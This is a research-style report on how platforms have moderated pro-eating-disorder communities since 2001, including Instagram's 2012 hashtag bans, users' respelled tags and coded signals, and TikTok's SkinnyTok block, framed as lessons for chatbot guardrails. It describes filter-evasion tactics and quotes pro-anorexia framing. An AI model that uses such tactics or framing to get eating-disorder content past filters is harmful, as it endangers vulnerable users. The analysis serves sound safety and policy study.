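# Lessons from pro-eating-disorder moderation for generative model guardrails

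## What are pro-eating-disorder communities, and how have platforms moderated them?

Pro-eating-disorder (pro-ED) communities are online groups whose members encourage or accept disordered eating, often while giving one another a lot of support. Since 2001, internet companies have tried to suppress them by hiding search results, deleting posts, displaying warnings and closing forums. Generative models, the systems behind chatbots and image generators, now receive requests for similar material and refuse many of them. The question is whether two decades of blocking this content can help us predict how well those refusals will work.

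In this report, a guardrail is any measure that limits what a generative model will produce, whether the developer trains it into the model or adds it as a separate filter. A refusal is a response in which the model declines to answer all or part of a request.

Eating disorders are mental illnesses, not just extreme diets. People with anorexia nervosa keep their weight dangerously low and dread gaining any. People with bulimia nervosa binge and then try to undo the binge. Digitale (2010) reported that anorexia affects about 1 percent of young women and bulimia about 2 percent, with smaller numbers of men. Estimates of the death rate for anorexia vary widely, partly because researchers followed their patients for different lengths of time. Boyer (2008), in her bill in the French parliament, *Proposition de loi visant à combattre l'incitation à l'anorexie*, gave a rate of 5.6 percent after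 ten years and more than 20 percent in longer studies. The psychiatrist Philippe Jeammet told a French Senate hearing two months later that it was 7 to 10 percent. Even the lowest of these figures is very high for a psychiatric illness.

### What members find there

The first pro-ED sites appeared in the late 1990s on free web hosts, and Time's *Anorexia Goes High Tech* counted more than 400 by the summer of 2001. They typically had an entrance notice warning outsiders away, the author's own story, advice, message boards and thinspiration (images or text meant to motivate extreme thinness).

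Researchers have disagreed about pro-eating-disorder communities from the start. In *Ten years of Ana*, a review of the first decade of research, Casilli, Tubaro and Araya describe a dispute over whether to treat anorexia as a disease or a lifestyle, and a related one over whether the sites endanger their members or help them. They note that the support members receive sometimes leads them towards treatment and sometimes makes them more resistant to it.

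Some proponents of the lifestyle view are militant. *A Secret Society of the Starving* (Udovitch, 2002), a long magazine report, quotes a site whose opening page presented anorexia as a triumph of the will, with no victims. Most of what Udovitch read was sadder and less certain. An 18-year-old told Udovitch that people criticized her when she skipped lunch, and that at the end of the day she could go online and talk to others who knew how she felt and would not judge her. A woman who ran her own site had posted the same message there and on recovery sites, where, she said, people corrected her language. She wanted someone to acknowledge that she had the feeling before telling her it was mistaken.

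Udovitch was sympathetic but unpersuaded. On the boards she read, members asked far more often how to cope with the physical effects of starving than for comfort when they felt low, and nobody who replied to the first kind of question suggested that the person stop. Ward (2007) gives a reason in *'I Love You to the Bones'*, an ethnography of a single forum. The forum's participants treated anorexia as a condition to maintain because it gave them stability and control, and the group offered guidance in managing it without judgement. If that is right, moderators cannot simply delete encouragement of the disorder and keep the support, since a kind reply may well be both.

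The sociologist Paola Tubaro takes a more favourable view in *"Pro" ana?*, which draws on an online survey of users in French and English. She sees the groups as an imperfect stand-in for medical care, serving people who are at an early stage of illness, whom hospitals do not consider ill enough to admit, or who live far from a specialist clinic. One respondent told her that the internet had shown her she was not the only one going through this. Others kept the forum strictly separate from family, school and Facebook so that they could talk about their illness without everyone they knew watching. Udovitch spoke to a few site owners and members, and Tubaro heard from those willing to fill in a questionnaire, so neither can say how typical her informants were. Both heard informants complain that the places meant for people like them had not listened.

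### Four ways to restrict a community

"Banning" pro-ED content can mean at least four different things, and they leave very different amounts of it in place.

A search ban blocks the results for a term but leaves the posts up, open to anyone who follows the author, has a link or thinks of another word to search for. A content advisory is weaker, because it puts a warning or an offer of help in front of the results and the user can click past it. Pro-ED communities used similar warnings before platforms did. The entrance notice that Time quotes told visitors to turn back if they were in recovery or had no eating disorder, and the magazine's writer suspected that a young woman on the verge of anorexia would take this as a dare. In October 2006 the Dutch blog host punt.nl tried a warning with the opposite purpose, showing visitors to pro-ED blogs a disparaging message and links to recovery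 sites before letting them through.

Post removal takes down individual items. A person or software has to find and judge each one, and the author usually keeps their account and followers and can post again. A community ban closes a whole forum or group, so the platform doesn't have to judge each post. The ban removes the thinspiration, but also the archive, the moderators' house rules and any comfort members were giving each other. Some platforms also ban the members, while others let them keep their accounts, so they can still look for one another.

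### The first closures, 2001 to 2008

Yahoo, which hosted user-made clubs on any subject, was the first large company to act. On 26 July 2001, an American charity, the National Association of Anorexia Nervosa and Associated Disorders, asked Yahoo's chief executive to remove the pro-ED sites. By 30 July, Time reported, 21 of an estimated 115 had gone. The charity sent Yahoo a note of thanks, but a spokeswoman replied that the removals were "definitely not a reaction" to the request. She pointed to the company's terms of service, under which it removed content whose sole purpose was to create harm or incite hate. *Plug pulled on 'how to starve' sites*, a New Zealand newspaper report by Carter, also attributed the removals to a sharp rise in the number of sites. It said that Yahoo did not patrol its clubs, but that if a user complained about one, someone looked at it and decided what to do.

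Udovitch writes that a number of other hosts closed pro-ED sites in the autumn of 2001, under pressure from a second charity, the National Eating Disorders Association. The Academy for Eating Disorders' *Pro-Anorexia Websites*, a statement by the main professional body in the field, noted that Yahoo had removed its sites but that MSN, Microsoft's online service, had not. Poynter (2002) reported in October that former sufferers and eating-disorder organisations were trying to push the sites off Yahoo and America Online, then a leading internet provider, but that the sites still appeared to be growing.

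Some companies chose not to remove pro-ED communities. In August 2007 a staff member at the blogging service LiveJournal rejected a complaint about a pro-anorexia community, arguing that suspending it would make nobody well, while leaving it up let members know they were not alone and made it more likely that friends or relatives would notice and help them get treatment. MySpace, then a leading social network, gave a more practical reason, saying it often could not tell support groups from groups that promoted the illness. It ran advertisements for recovery organisations on members' profiles instead. Microsoft, by contrast, closed four pro-ED sites on its Spanish-language blogging service in November 2007 at the request of a Catalan internet regulator.

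### Attempts at a criminal law

By 2008 politicians had begun to question whether moderation should be left to companies. In Britain that February, 40 members of parliament signed an early day motion, a statement of opinion with no legal force, to urge the government to act.

France went much further. Boyer's bill, registered on 3 April 2008, made it an offence to provoke a person to seek excessive thinness by encouraging prolonged food restriction that endangered life or health. The penalty was two years in prison and a fine of €30,000, or three years and €45,000 if the person died. Boyer modelled this on the existing offence of provoking suicide. The version that the National Assembly passed on 15 April added a second offence, of propaganda or advertising for ways of becoming excessively thin. This was needed because "provocation" in French law must be addressed to a particular person,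 and pro-ED sites generally address nobody in particular.

The Senate's social affairs committee then strongly criticised the bill. Schillinger (2008), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Affaires sociales*, reported that every specialist she had heard agreed that nobody can provoke anorexia in a person without a predisposition to it. She was convinced that most of the people writing the sites were adolescents and young adults who were ill themselves, and argued that a trial would damage their chances of recovery and give the movement a martyr. She also found no sign of demand for the proposed offence, since the authorities had never told prosecutors to pursue the sites under existing law and no case had reached a court.

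Her practical objections bear more directly on moderation. The sites had already been through several waves of closures since 2001. She wrote that removing incriminating keywords from a search engine made the sites less visible but didn't stop anyone seriously looking for them. Groups were also moving from open websites to neutral-looking discussion boards and private messages, which left no public page to prosecute. And a reader determined to stay ill could take what she wanted even from sites that condemned the movement or promoted recovery, which legislators could prevent only by forbidding all talk of anorexia.

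The argument about provocation is the weakest of these. A law could target people who make existing patients worse without assuming that websites cause anorexia, and Schillinger herself thought the sites probably worsened patients' illness and delayed treatment. Her committee settled on an odd compromise that banned publicly promoting eating disorders, self-mutilation or other gravely dangerous behaviour but set no penalty. The Sénat's *Tableau comparatif* prints this version beside the Assembly's text. The bill stalled at that stage.

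In June 2014, according to Tubaro, a group of Italian members of parliament proposed prison terms and fines for people who publish pro-ED sites. In April 2015, France's Assemblée nationale adopted a large health bill that again penalised incitement to excessive thinness. The Senate removed that article, and in November the deputies deleted it too. Lemorton, Laclais and colleagues (2015), in *Amendement No 714*, argued that prosecution would stigmatise people who were already fragile, and that bans drove them into closed groups that families and doctors could hardly reach. They wanted more treatment places (France had 22 specialist centres) and an informed medical presence on the sites.

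The deputies' main evidence for the claim about closed groups came from ANAMIA, a French research project led by Tubaro and her fellow sociologist Antonio Casilli. The two were already campaigning against the measure, according to Casilli's institute, i3. That does not make the claim false, and a national federation of eating-disorder associations had also urged deputies to vote against the measure.

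### From 2012 to the rules of 2026

Meanwhile the communities had moved to social media, where users could reach an audience by tagging posts instead of running a site. In February 2012 the Huffington Post published an exposé of thinspiration blogs on Tumblr, a blogging platform popular with teenagers. Later that month, after consulting the National Eating Disorders Association, Tumblr announced that it would shut down blogs that actively promoted self-harm, including eating disorders. It would also show anyone who searched for common pro-ED terms a content advisory listing organisations that could help. Pinterest, a site for collecting images, changed its terms of service in March to forbid such content. In April Instagram banned searches for some tags and added content advisories to others, and users responded by respelling the tags.

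Three platforms thus changed their rules within about ten weeks of one newspaper article. In 2001, the first known closures came four days after a charity's letter. The timing suggests that publicity strongly influenced when companies acted, whatever their terms of service already said. Yahoo denied this.

Reddit, a site made up of user-run forums, closed its large pro-ED forums in November 2018, and some of their members regrouped in others. TikTok has relied heavily on restricting searches. After press reports in 2020 that users could easily find pro-ED videos there, it blocked more search terms and directed people who tried them to a helpline or charity. It did so again in June 2025, when French and European officials complained about a popular weight-loss tag. Blocking these searches did not remove the videos, which had to be taken down separately.

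As of 2026, all the large platforms forbid content that promotes eating disorders, and most allow recovery content, meaning posts by or for people who are trying to get better. Since 2024, Instagram has also hidden posts about eating disorders from teenagers, even when a friend shares them. These include some posts that it lets adults see.

Legislators have dropped the idea of prosecuting people who write pro-ED material and now regulate the companies that host it. Britain's Online Safety Act puts content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for an eating disorder in the category from which services must protect children most strictly, along with pornography and content that encourages suicide. Since July 2025, services that allow such content have had to check users' ages and keep children away from it, and the regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide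 revenue. The European Union's Digital Services Act is less specific. It requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to minors and to users' mental health. Neither law makes it a crime for an adult to post or read pro-ED material, so the platforms' own terms still largely determine what stays up for adults.

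## What happened when Instagram restricted 17 hashtags?

In April 2012, Instagram introduced search bans and content advisories for certain pro-ED hashtags, words marked with # that users add to posts so that others can find them. Users could still add the restricted tags to their posts. *Thyghgapp* (Chancellor, Pater and colleagues, 2016) measured how users responded, based on about 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. It was the first large quantitative study of pro-ED communities on Instagram after the restrictions, and the usual summary is that the bans made things worse.

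There is good evidence that users got around the bans by respelling the tags, but much weaker evidence that the bans caused pro-ED activity to grow or become more harmful.

### Collecting the posts

The researchers collected their data in late 2014 through Instagram's API, which did not return posts for banned tags, so they had to find the community through other tags. *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up on the same data, describes the steps. The team collected posts under nine eating-disorder tags that Instagram had not banned for 30 days, then identified the 222 most popular tags related to pro-ED behaviour. They discarded tags that were ambiguous or about recovery, which left 72. They used these to gather a far larger set of posts and removed every post that carried a recovery tag, leaving 6.5 million.

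Next they checked the 200 most popular tags by hand and found 17 that Instagram had restricted, eight with a search ban and nine with a content advisory. These 17 tags are the roots. To find lexical variants, which are respellings that keep a root's meaning, they wrote search patterns that fixed some of the root's letters and let the rest vary. People then read the matches and kept those that still meant the same thing. A root and its variants together make a chain. This left 672 variants, about 40 per root. One root, "thighgap", which refers to a space between the thighs, had 107, according to Georgia Tech's press release *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help*.

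The researchers measured how much a variant differed from its root using Levenshtein edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. The variant in the paper's title, "thyghgapp", has a distance of two from "thighgap" because it replaces the i with a y and adds a p at the end.

A program finds the distance between two words by building up from their beginnings. D(i, j) is the distance between the first i characters of one word and the first j characters of the other. If either beginning is empty, the distance is the length of the other. Otherwise, D(i, j) is the smallest of D(i−1, j) + 1 (a deletion), D(i, j−1) + 1 (an insertion), and D(i−1, j−1) + c, where c is 0 if the last characters of the two beginnings match and 1 if they don't. The last value the program computes is the distance between the whole words.

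Edit distance weights every change equally, so adding a plural "s" counts as much as disguising a vowel. It also doesn't directly measure how hard a spelling is for a moderator to recognise.

Chancellor and colleagues found that the spellings in a chain tended to move further from the root over time. They measured this drift as "momentum", which averaged 1.3, and concluded that increasingly complex variants had emerged after the restrictions.

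### What happened to the tags

The search bans reduced the use of the banned words. Posts with the eight banned roots fell by 13 to 78 percent (mean 52 percent), while posts with the nine roots that carried advisories rose by 9 to 37 percent (mean 22 percent).

Search bans may have had a different effect from advisories because people use hashtags to be found, which a ban prevents and an advisory does not. But the tags themselves also differed, because Instagram did not choose at random which ones to ban. According to BuzzFeed News' *Why Eating Disorders Are So Hard For Instagram And Tumblr To Combat*, the company put advisories on tags that people associated with self-harm but that did not necessarily promote it. Such tags have a wider range of users and might have kept growing even if Instagram had banned them from search.

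The variants made up for some of the loss, but very unevenly. On average they drew about 70 percent fewer posts than their roots, yet in four of the banned chains the variants outgrew the root. Stewart and colleagues also report that 51.9 percent of all posts contained at least one variant. Both figures can be true if the average weights every chain equally and a few very large chains supply most of the posts.

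Any comparison between banned roots and their variants also favours the variants, because the collection undercounts posts tagged with the roots. The interface would not return results for a banned tag, so the team collected a post with a banned root only if it also carried another tag they were tracking.

This gap matters less for the 52 percent fall. The researchers collected all their data in 2014, so the gap affects posts from both before and after the ban. It would distort the fall only if users had changed how many other tags they added. Users who still wanted an audience after the ban had a reason to add more, which would have brought more of the later posts into the collection. In that case, the true fall was larger than the measured one.

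We also can't attribute the whole fall to the loss of search results. The Next Web's *Instagram restricts ‘thinspiration’ hashtags* (2012) reprints the new guidelines, in which Instagram also threatened to disable, without warning, any account that urged users to embrace an eating disorder. Some people may have dropped the best-known tags for fear of losing their accounts. Others may have lost their accounts, and their posts would then be missing from the data because the researchers could collect only what was still public in late 2014.

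### Did the bans cause the respelling?

Users misspell hashtags for many reasons, including carelessness and fashion, so Stewart and colleagues compared Instagram with Twitter, which did not restrict pro-ED hashtags at the time. In a sample of 4,043 tweets from January 2012 to June 2014 that contained one of the roots or variants, 15.0 percent had a variant. The share on Instagram was more than three times as high, and it rose by 13.1 percentage points after the ban, while Twitter's share did not change significantly. Of the 608 tweets with a variant, only 23 had a variant more than one edit from its root. None of those 23 reached Twitter's 140-character limit, and they averaged about 70 characters, so lack of space probably does not explain why Twitter users kept to simple spellings.

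The comparison with Twitter is the best evidence that Instagram's restrictions encouraged respelling, because a general fashion for odd spellings should have appeared on both sites. It isn't conclusive, though. The sample of tweets is much smaller than the Instagram data and covers only about three months before the ban, so it could have missed a modest change. Instagram's users were also somewhat more likely than Twitter's to be women.

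The bans caused less respelling than the 51.9 percent figure suggests. If the share of posts containing a variant rose by 13 points and averaged about 52 percent over the whole period, then well over a third of posts must have contained one before Instagram banned anything. This is partly because some variants are ordinary English. "Bulimic" and "eatingdisorders" are among the three most common variants one edit from a root. People who typed them in 2011 were not evading a filter, and most people who typed them in 2014 probably weren't either.

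The claim that spellings grew steadily more elaborate needs a similar discount. Stewart and colleagues grouped the variants by their distance from the root:

| Edits from the root | Distinct variants | Share of all posts with such a variant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 253 | 41.1% |
| 2 | 221 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 108 | 9.6% |
| 4 | 50 | 10.4% |

The shares collapse at two edits and recover at three and four, whereas we would expect them to shrink with distance if users had moved outwards step by step as Instagram caught up with them. A single chain of variants seems to explain this pattern. The most common variant at three edits is a group name with three digits on the end, and the two most common at four edits add an underscore to it. This chain also dominates the growth of variants in Chancellor and colleagues' results.

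The name with digits may not be a variant. Stewart and colleagues' slides for a conference talk on the follow-up list it among the 17 roots but also count it as a variant three edits away. If it is a root, the versions with an underscore are one edit from their root rather than four.

In the follow-up, the odds that a post contained a four-edit variant rose by about 4 percent a week, while the odds for one-edit variants fell slightly. Much of that rise may come from the spread of one popular label, which users copied unchanged. If so, it would be evidence that a community can adopt a new name together, rather than that hundreds of users kept inventing stranger spellings to evade a blocklist. Both happened to some extent. The 221 two-edit variants, such as "anarexyia", are mostly the kind of respelling the researchers had in mind, but very few posts used them.

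### Newcomers used the variants most

Stewart and colleagues also asked who was using the variants. They called a member a newcomer for the first ten weeks after that person's first pro-ED post in the data, and called members committed if their first and last such posts were at least ten weeks apart. Newcomers used variants most, then drifted back towards the standard spellings by four or five percentage points over their first 40 weeks. The community as a whole kept moving towards variants because each new wave of members started with more of them, and with spellings further from the standard, than the last.

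Newcomers who ended up staying were about 5 percent more likely to use a variant than those who soon left. This difference is small, and it depends on a narrow definition of staying, because the researchers saw members only when they used one of the tracked tags. Someone who switched to an unrelated code word or stopped tagging would appear to have left.

Stewart and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the role of newcomers. Newcomers may have been exaggerating the local custom to show that they belonged, or trying to claim a spelling as their own. Or some may have been former users whose accounts Instagram had disabled, returning under another name and taking more care. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and only the third treats the behaviour mainly as evasion. A simpler possibility is that people with no followers depend on search to be found, and have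 less reason to care whether a tag works once they have an audience.

Chancellor and colleagues had already found little overlap between the users of roots and the users of variants. The follow-up found a hint of the same pattern in posts. Of all the posts, 51.9 percent contained a variant and 51 percent contained a variant but no root, so only about 1 percent contained both. Many of those using the variants therefore seem to have been different people, or at least different accounts, from those using the roots. Users who switched to a respelling after meeting a banned word may have been a minority.

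### Did the bans make things worse?

The claim that participation and support increased rests mainly on one result. Posts with variant hashtags received about 30 percent more likes and 15 percent more comments than posts with the original ones. In the paper's abstract, this became "increased participation and support". Georgia Tech went further in its press release, announcing that users had invented new words and thereby raised participation and support in pro-ED groups by up to 30 percent. Later in the same release, Munmun De Choudhury, one of the researchers, correctly states that likes and comments were 15 to 30 percent higher on the new tags than on the originals.

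The press then left out the likes and comments. TechRadar's *If you ban Instagram hashtags you'll only make them stronger* reported that the variants had grown by 15 to 30 percent more than the original. Ko, Mou and Matias (2016) more cautiously wrote in *The Obligation To Experiment* that the restrictions "may have made the problem worse."

A gap in likes between two kinds of post does not show that participation changed over time. The study also has no comparison for how much participation there would have been without the bans, so it cannot show that they increased it. The paper acknowledges that it cannot establish causation.

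The gap in likes is also weak evidence that respelling itself attracted support. Variants became more common over time, so posts that contain them may be later on average, and Instagram was growing fast. According to BuzzFeed News, it went from 1 million users to 15 million during 2011. By mid-April 2012 it had more than 40 million, and WGBH's *Instagram seen adding 10 million users in past 10 days* (2012) attributed much of the latest jump to the Android app released on 3 April. Fortune's *Instagram leaves Twitter in the dust with 300 million active users* (2014) gives the figure for December 2014, a month after the data end. Far more people could have liked a post from 2014 than one from 2011, however its tags were spelled.

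The Android release makes before-and-after comparisons especially difficult. Instagram did not give a date for its tag restrictions, and Stewart and colleagues put it at 1 April 2012, two days before the Android app came out. The press did not report the new rules until around 21 April, when The Next Web named just three tags as unsearchable and said that the warnings would follow in a later update. The researchers identified the 17 restricted tags by checking in 2014, and Instagram could have added some of them at any time between 2012 and then, perhaps because their use was growing. User growth may well explain part of the rise in the use of tags with advisories, but it can't explain why the use of banned tags fell.

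Stewart and colleagues provide a better test of the difference in likes, using a statistical model that compares each member's posts with other posts by the same member. This removes the advantage of more popular members. The model also controls for the date, the number of tags and which root a post was about. With these controls, the presence of a variant made no significant difference to likes or comments. Likes rose weakly with edit distance. For a variant one edit from its root, which most of the respelled posts contained, the coefficients imply a gain of a few percent at most. Edit distance had no significant effect on comments. Most of the 30 percent gap therefore probably reflects who was posting, when, and with how many tags.

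In the press release, De Choudhury suggested how the ban might have increased engagement. Before it, someone who searched for a tag would find only that word. Afterwards, Instagram's search box offered dozens of similar terms that were not blocked, which gave people more to look at. This is plausible, and if it happened, it was a serious design failure. But the study can't test the explanation because it recorded posts and the responses to them, not what people searched for or how much they looked at.

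More worryingly, posts with variants were more likely than posts with roots to carry tags about self-harm, and their language expressed more isolation and more thoughts of suicide. If the bans pushed people towards self-harm, that would outweigh any fall in the use of a tag. But the same pattern could have several other causes.

One is again the dominant chain. *Understanding the Language of Self-Harm on Instagram* (Moreno, Ton and colleagues, 2016) studied the ambiguous tags that people used alongside a self-harm tag. Splinter's magazine report on the study, *Teens are using a secret language on Instagram to talk about self-harm*, lists the label with the digits among the tags the study found. A name that belongs partly to a self-harm community will appear beside self-harm tags. If posts under that name make up a large share of the variants, they could produce much of the difference without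 any change in the people who had been using the banned roots.

The passage of time could also explain why posts under the variant spellings looked more severe. *The romanticisation of mental health problems in adolescents and its implications*, a review of research on young people, summarises a separate study in which people posting pro-ED content on Instagram showed increasingly severe signs of mental illness over the years, so later posts would look worse than earlier ones whatever their spelling. Moderation is another possible explanation. The same review describes research by Chancellor and colleagues in which removed pro-ED posts were associated with a higher risk of self-harm and suicide. Moderators could find posts under the well-known roots more easily than posts under obscure variants. If they removed more of the worst posts under the roots before the researchers collected their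 data, the remaining ones would look milder than the full original set.

The bans may also have changed who stayed. Suppose 100 people use a tag, 20 of them severely ill, and a ban drives away 60 of the other 80. Half of the remaining group is now severely ill, up from a fifth, though nobody's health has changed. This may still be bad for those who remain, since they have lost the company of people who were less ill. Whether it is worse overall depends on what happened to the 60 who left, whom the study could not follow.

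None of this shows that the bans were harmless. Chancellor and colleagues found pro-ED communities still active on Instagram more than two years later, and some of the posts under the new spellings came from people in obvious distress. The search ban did not get rid of the community, but we can't tell from this evidence whether it left the community larger, or its members more ill, than they would have been otherwise.

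### Respelled tags and recovery

The Instagram researchers excluded posts with recovery tags from their analysis. That was reasonable for a study of pro-ED content, but we can't use their data to see how the restrictions affected people who were trying to recover. Later work on TikTok suggests that people in recovery also respell tags.

For *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024), Bickham, Kazemi-Nia and colleagues collected 14,816 TikTok videos about body image, dieting and eating disorders, posted between December 2016 and April 2023. They classed ten of the 612 most common hashtags as attempts to evade moderation. They then grouped tags that often appeared on the same videos, and all ten fell into the group about recovery. When they watched the videos, they found that those under the five most common of these tags often gave advice on recovery or described the damage an eating disorder does. Many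 videos under another of the ten tags, however, glorified the illness.

TikTok had blocked searches for three of the ten, and it had also blocked a standard recovery tag. This is one plausible reason for people in recovery to misspell their tags, since they need another word when a filter blocks the ordinary one.

*Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) supports the same conclusion. It used GPT-4, a language model, to summarise the descriptions of TikTok videos under a similar list of tags, and most of the summaries were about recovery and mutual support. Descriptions are weaker evidence than the videos themselves, since someone who expects moderation may make a description sound more wholesome than the video is. Bickham and colleagues also found more fear and sadness in the descriptions under evasive tags than under ordinary ones, although optimism was the most common emotion. They took the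 negative emotions as a sign of possible risk, but these could equally come from people describing honestly what recovery is like.

A respelled tag is therefore poor evidence of what a post contains. A platform that blocks every variant it can find will also block some people who are encouraging one another to eat, and the TikTok data may include many such people.

### What the researchers recommended

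In the press release, Stevie Chancellor, who led the study, proposed that Instagram allow searches for pro-ED tags but add links to sources of help on the page that follows. She also suggested that the search box offer recovery terms instead of similar pro-ED terms. According to *The romanticisation of mental health problems in adolescents and its implications*, Chancellor and colleagues also advise platforms to try to detect new variants before they spread.

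The proposal about the search box follows most directly from what the study found. If bans leave people with a list of similar tags to click on, the company can change the list without blocking another word. The landing page is harder to judge. It resembles the advisories that Instagram was already using, and the use of those nine tags went up. The advisories might still have led some people to help without making the tags less popular, but the study didn't measure that. Later trials of redirection do measure whether people accept help. Moreno and colleagues also found that only a third of the relevant self-harm tags produced a warning. Detecting variants early would probably make a ban more effective, but given the TikTok findings, it would need a way to tell which variants people in recovery use.

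Ko and colleagues concluded more broadly that technology companies have an obligation to test the effects of measures like these. Instagram was well placed to do this in 2012. It could have chosen at random which of the tags to restrict first and compared them with the rest a few months later, using its own records of searches and views as well as posts. Users who moved from a restricted tag to an unrestricted one would have made the comparison less clear. Even so, we would have learned more about whether the bans made things worse than anyone could from the posts still public in 2014.

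## How did users find each other without the banned words?

Even if Instagram had blocked every respelling of its restricted tags on the first day, people could still have posted without hashtags, or under an ordinary word that the community had given a second meaning. A platform usually can't block an ordinary word, because that would also hide unrelated posts that use it.

On video platforms, the meaning may come from how images, music and text combine. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (Shaveet, Sramek et al., 2026) describes a video that shows an empty bowl, with a slow song about wanting a perfect body, the word "breakfast" on the screen and a hashtag that is innocent elsewhere. Each part is harmless alone, but people who know the community would understand the combination. Chatbots receive similar requests, in which the user never mentions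 an eating disorder.

### Most of the posts had no hashtags

For *Beyond the hashtag* (2018), the media researcher Ysabel Gerrard used new accounts on Instagram, Tumblr and Pinterest to look for pro-ED posts without searching for hashtags. Instagram restricted searches for pro-ED tags but not searches for people, and Gerrard's searches for five well-known terms led to 96 accounts, 74 of them public. Only 561 of the 1,612 posts from the public accounts had a hashtag.

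Tumblr let users follow topics as well as people. Gerrard followed nine terms related to eating disorders, and Tumblr began recommending blogs. Gerrard excluded blogs that described themselves as pro-recovery, coded 20 posts from each of 50 others, and found hashtags on 218 of the 1,000 posts. Across both platforms, 70 percent of the posts had no hashtag.

Gerrard thinks users avoided tags because they knew platforms were watching them. Some clearly knew about moderation, since they mentioned in their profiles that they had lost an earlier account. But plenty of people never use hashtags, and the study has no comparison group, such as fitness accounts, to show whether these users tagged less than usual. The 70 percent figure therefore measures how much a search for tags would miss, not how many people were hiding.

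The Instagram accounts weren't especially well hidden either. Gerrard found them through pro-ED terms in their names or profiles, so Instagram could have found them with the word list it already had and closed this gap in its search ban. Because Gerrard searched by these terms, the sample leaves out anyone who avoided them altogether, and a word list can't find those people.

Existing members needed search less because they already followed one another. Gerrard suggests that search bans mainly protect people who are curious about the community but haven't joined it. This fits the earlier Instagram data, in which newcomers used respelled tags the most.

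### Signals with more than one meaning

Without tags, users relied on other signs to recognize each other. Many put weight goals in their profiles. People with fitness and nutrition accounts do this too, often with the same abbreviations, so the only difference may be the number. A moderator who doesn't know the person's height can't easily tell whether that number is unhealthy, and according to Gerrard may have only a few seconds to decide. Some people with eating disorders also have goals that aren't dangerously low.

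Photographs are no easier to moderate. Many of those in Gerrard's sample were in black and white and looked like fashion photography. Pinterest's guidelines used a picture of a slender woman's body, with a caption about healthy meals, as an example of acceptable content, and explained that the focus was on nutrition and fitness. Gerrard asks in *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* what a moderator should do with the same picture without the caption. Pinterest's explanation depends on the caption, so the moderator can't use it to decide.

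Some users added a statement that they weren't promoting anything, or that the account was only for themselves. Gerrard calls these "disclaimers of denial" and reads them partly as a performance for moderators. Some may be sincere, since a person can want to record an illness without wanting anyone else to copy it. Moderators who treat the disclaimer as a sign of guilt will remove those people's accounts, but if they always believe it, anyone can use it as cover.

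Wellness vocabulary causes a similar problem. Marie Claire quotes the profile of a prominent weight-loss influencer, who presented thinness as a matter of mindset and discipline and denied that it was disordered. Much ordinary diet advice sounds like this, so a platform that removed everything like it would take down a lot of lawful and popular material, some of it useful.

Recovery labels can also be misleading. *Blurring the Boundaries* summarises an analysis of 150 TikTok posts with a recovery tag, in which transformation videos often opened with something close to thinspiration before turning to recovery. Young people interviewed for *‘Falling down the rabbit hole’* said gym and fitness videos from apparently recovery-oriented accounts were unhelpful to them. The people who made the videos may have meant well, so a moderator who looks only for bad intentions will miss this kind of harm.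 But removing anything that might upset a patient will also remove a lot of recovery content.

### The platforms made the introductions

Platforms often recommended the posts to users, so they didn't need to look for a signal. Recommendation systems can choose posts without hashtags, using a person's past behaviour, such as which posts they save or watch to the end.

Gerrard posted nothing, followed no other users and liked no posts, but still steadily received pro-ED content. Pinterest sent almost daily emails and suggested searches about death and suicide beside one thinspiration image. After Gerrard saved some posts on Instagram, it recommended similar ones. When Gerrard followed "bulimia" on Tumblr, the app displayed an offer of help with a cheerful automatic message beneath it: "All the best things about bulimia will automatically show up on your dashboard."

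The companies failed to coordinate their own systems. They had decided that some of this material was harmful enough to restrict in search, but their recommendation systems kept distributing it, so people could still reach it without knowing about the search ban.

One researcher's experience can't show how often this happens to ordinary users, but researchers at Meta, which owns Instagram, surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year and then sampled the posts they had seen over three months. They were looking for "eating disorder adjacent" content, which Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) describes as posts that prominently display certain body parts, judge body types, or concern disordered eating or negative body image. According to Duan (段), who summarised the story for a Taiwanese news site, such posts made up 10.5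 percent of those seen by the 223 teenagers who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, compared with 3.3 percent for teenagers without such feelings.

Instagram's rules allow these posts, so this is not a measure of pro-ED content. Meta's researchers also cautioned that they had found only a correlation, and that some of the teenagers may have looked for the posts. Even so, the people most likely to be hurt by this material were seeing about three times as much of it, and a search ban does not reduce that exposure.

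Shaveet and colleagues cite a far larger gap on TikTok, where by one estimate people with eating disorders receive over 4,000 percent more pro-ED videos than people without. A percentage that large can arise when people without eating disorders receive very few of these videos. It also partly reflects users' own behavior, since watching such videos to the end leads the system to recommend more.

### TikTok blocks SkinnyTok

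In 2025, French and European officials complained about SkinnyTok, a tag that users added to videos about extreme weight loss. The Washington Times (2025) reported that France's digital minister, Clara Chappaz, had been working with European regulators since April to get platforms to act. On 3 June, TikTok said it had blocked search results for the tag because it "has become linked to unhealthy weight loss content." The company didn't say when it had blocked them, according to The Star's *TikTok bans #SkinnyTok after European regulators raise concerns* (2025).

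Three weeks later, Michigan Public's *TikTok bans #SkinnyTok. But content promoting unhealthy eating persists* (2025) reported that pro-ED content was still on the platform. In January 2026, Olivia Little's *TikTok threw my account down a pro-eating disorder rabbit hole*, published by the watchdog group Media Matters, reported that TikTok was still recommending this content to the group's account. This confirms that users could still reach it through recommendations after the block, but one account can't show how many did.

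*Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (Saffari and Pierri, 2026) comes closest to a measurement. They set up TikTok accounts in France, Italy and Sweden with stated ages of 13, 16, 19 and 40. In April 2026, each account scrolled through its feed, searched for words linked to seven kinds of harm, and scrolled again. A language model then judged a sample of the videos and classed 35 to 56 percent of the search results as harmful, usually well above the share in the feed before the search.

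After the searches, the feeds went back to roughly their earlier level. TikTok's system depends heavily on how long people watch, and these accounts moved on from each video within about a second, so they gave it almost no sign of interest. This would explain the apparent contradiction with Gerrard's experience.

The audit can't show whether the SkinnyTok block worked, because it covers all kinds of harm, most commonly sexually suggestive content, and has no data from before the block. Like Instagram in 2012, TikTok could have tested the effect with its own records.

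### Could software recognise the posts?

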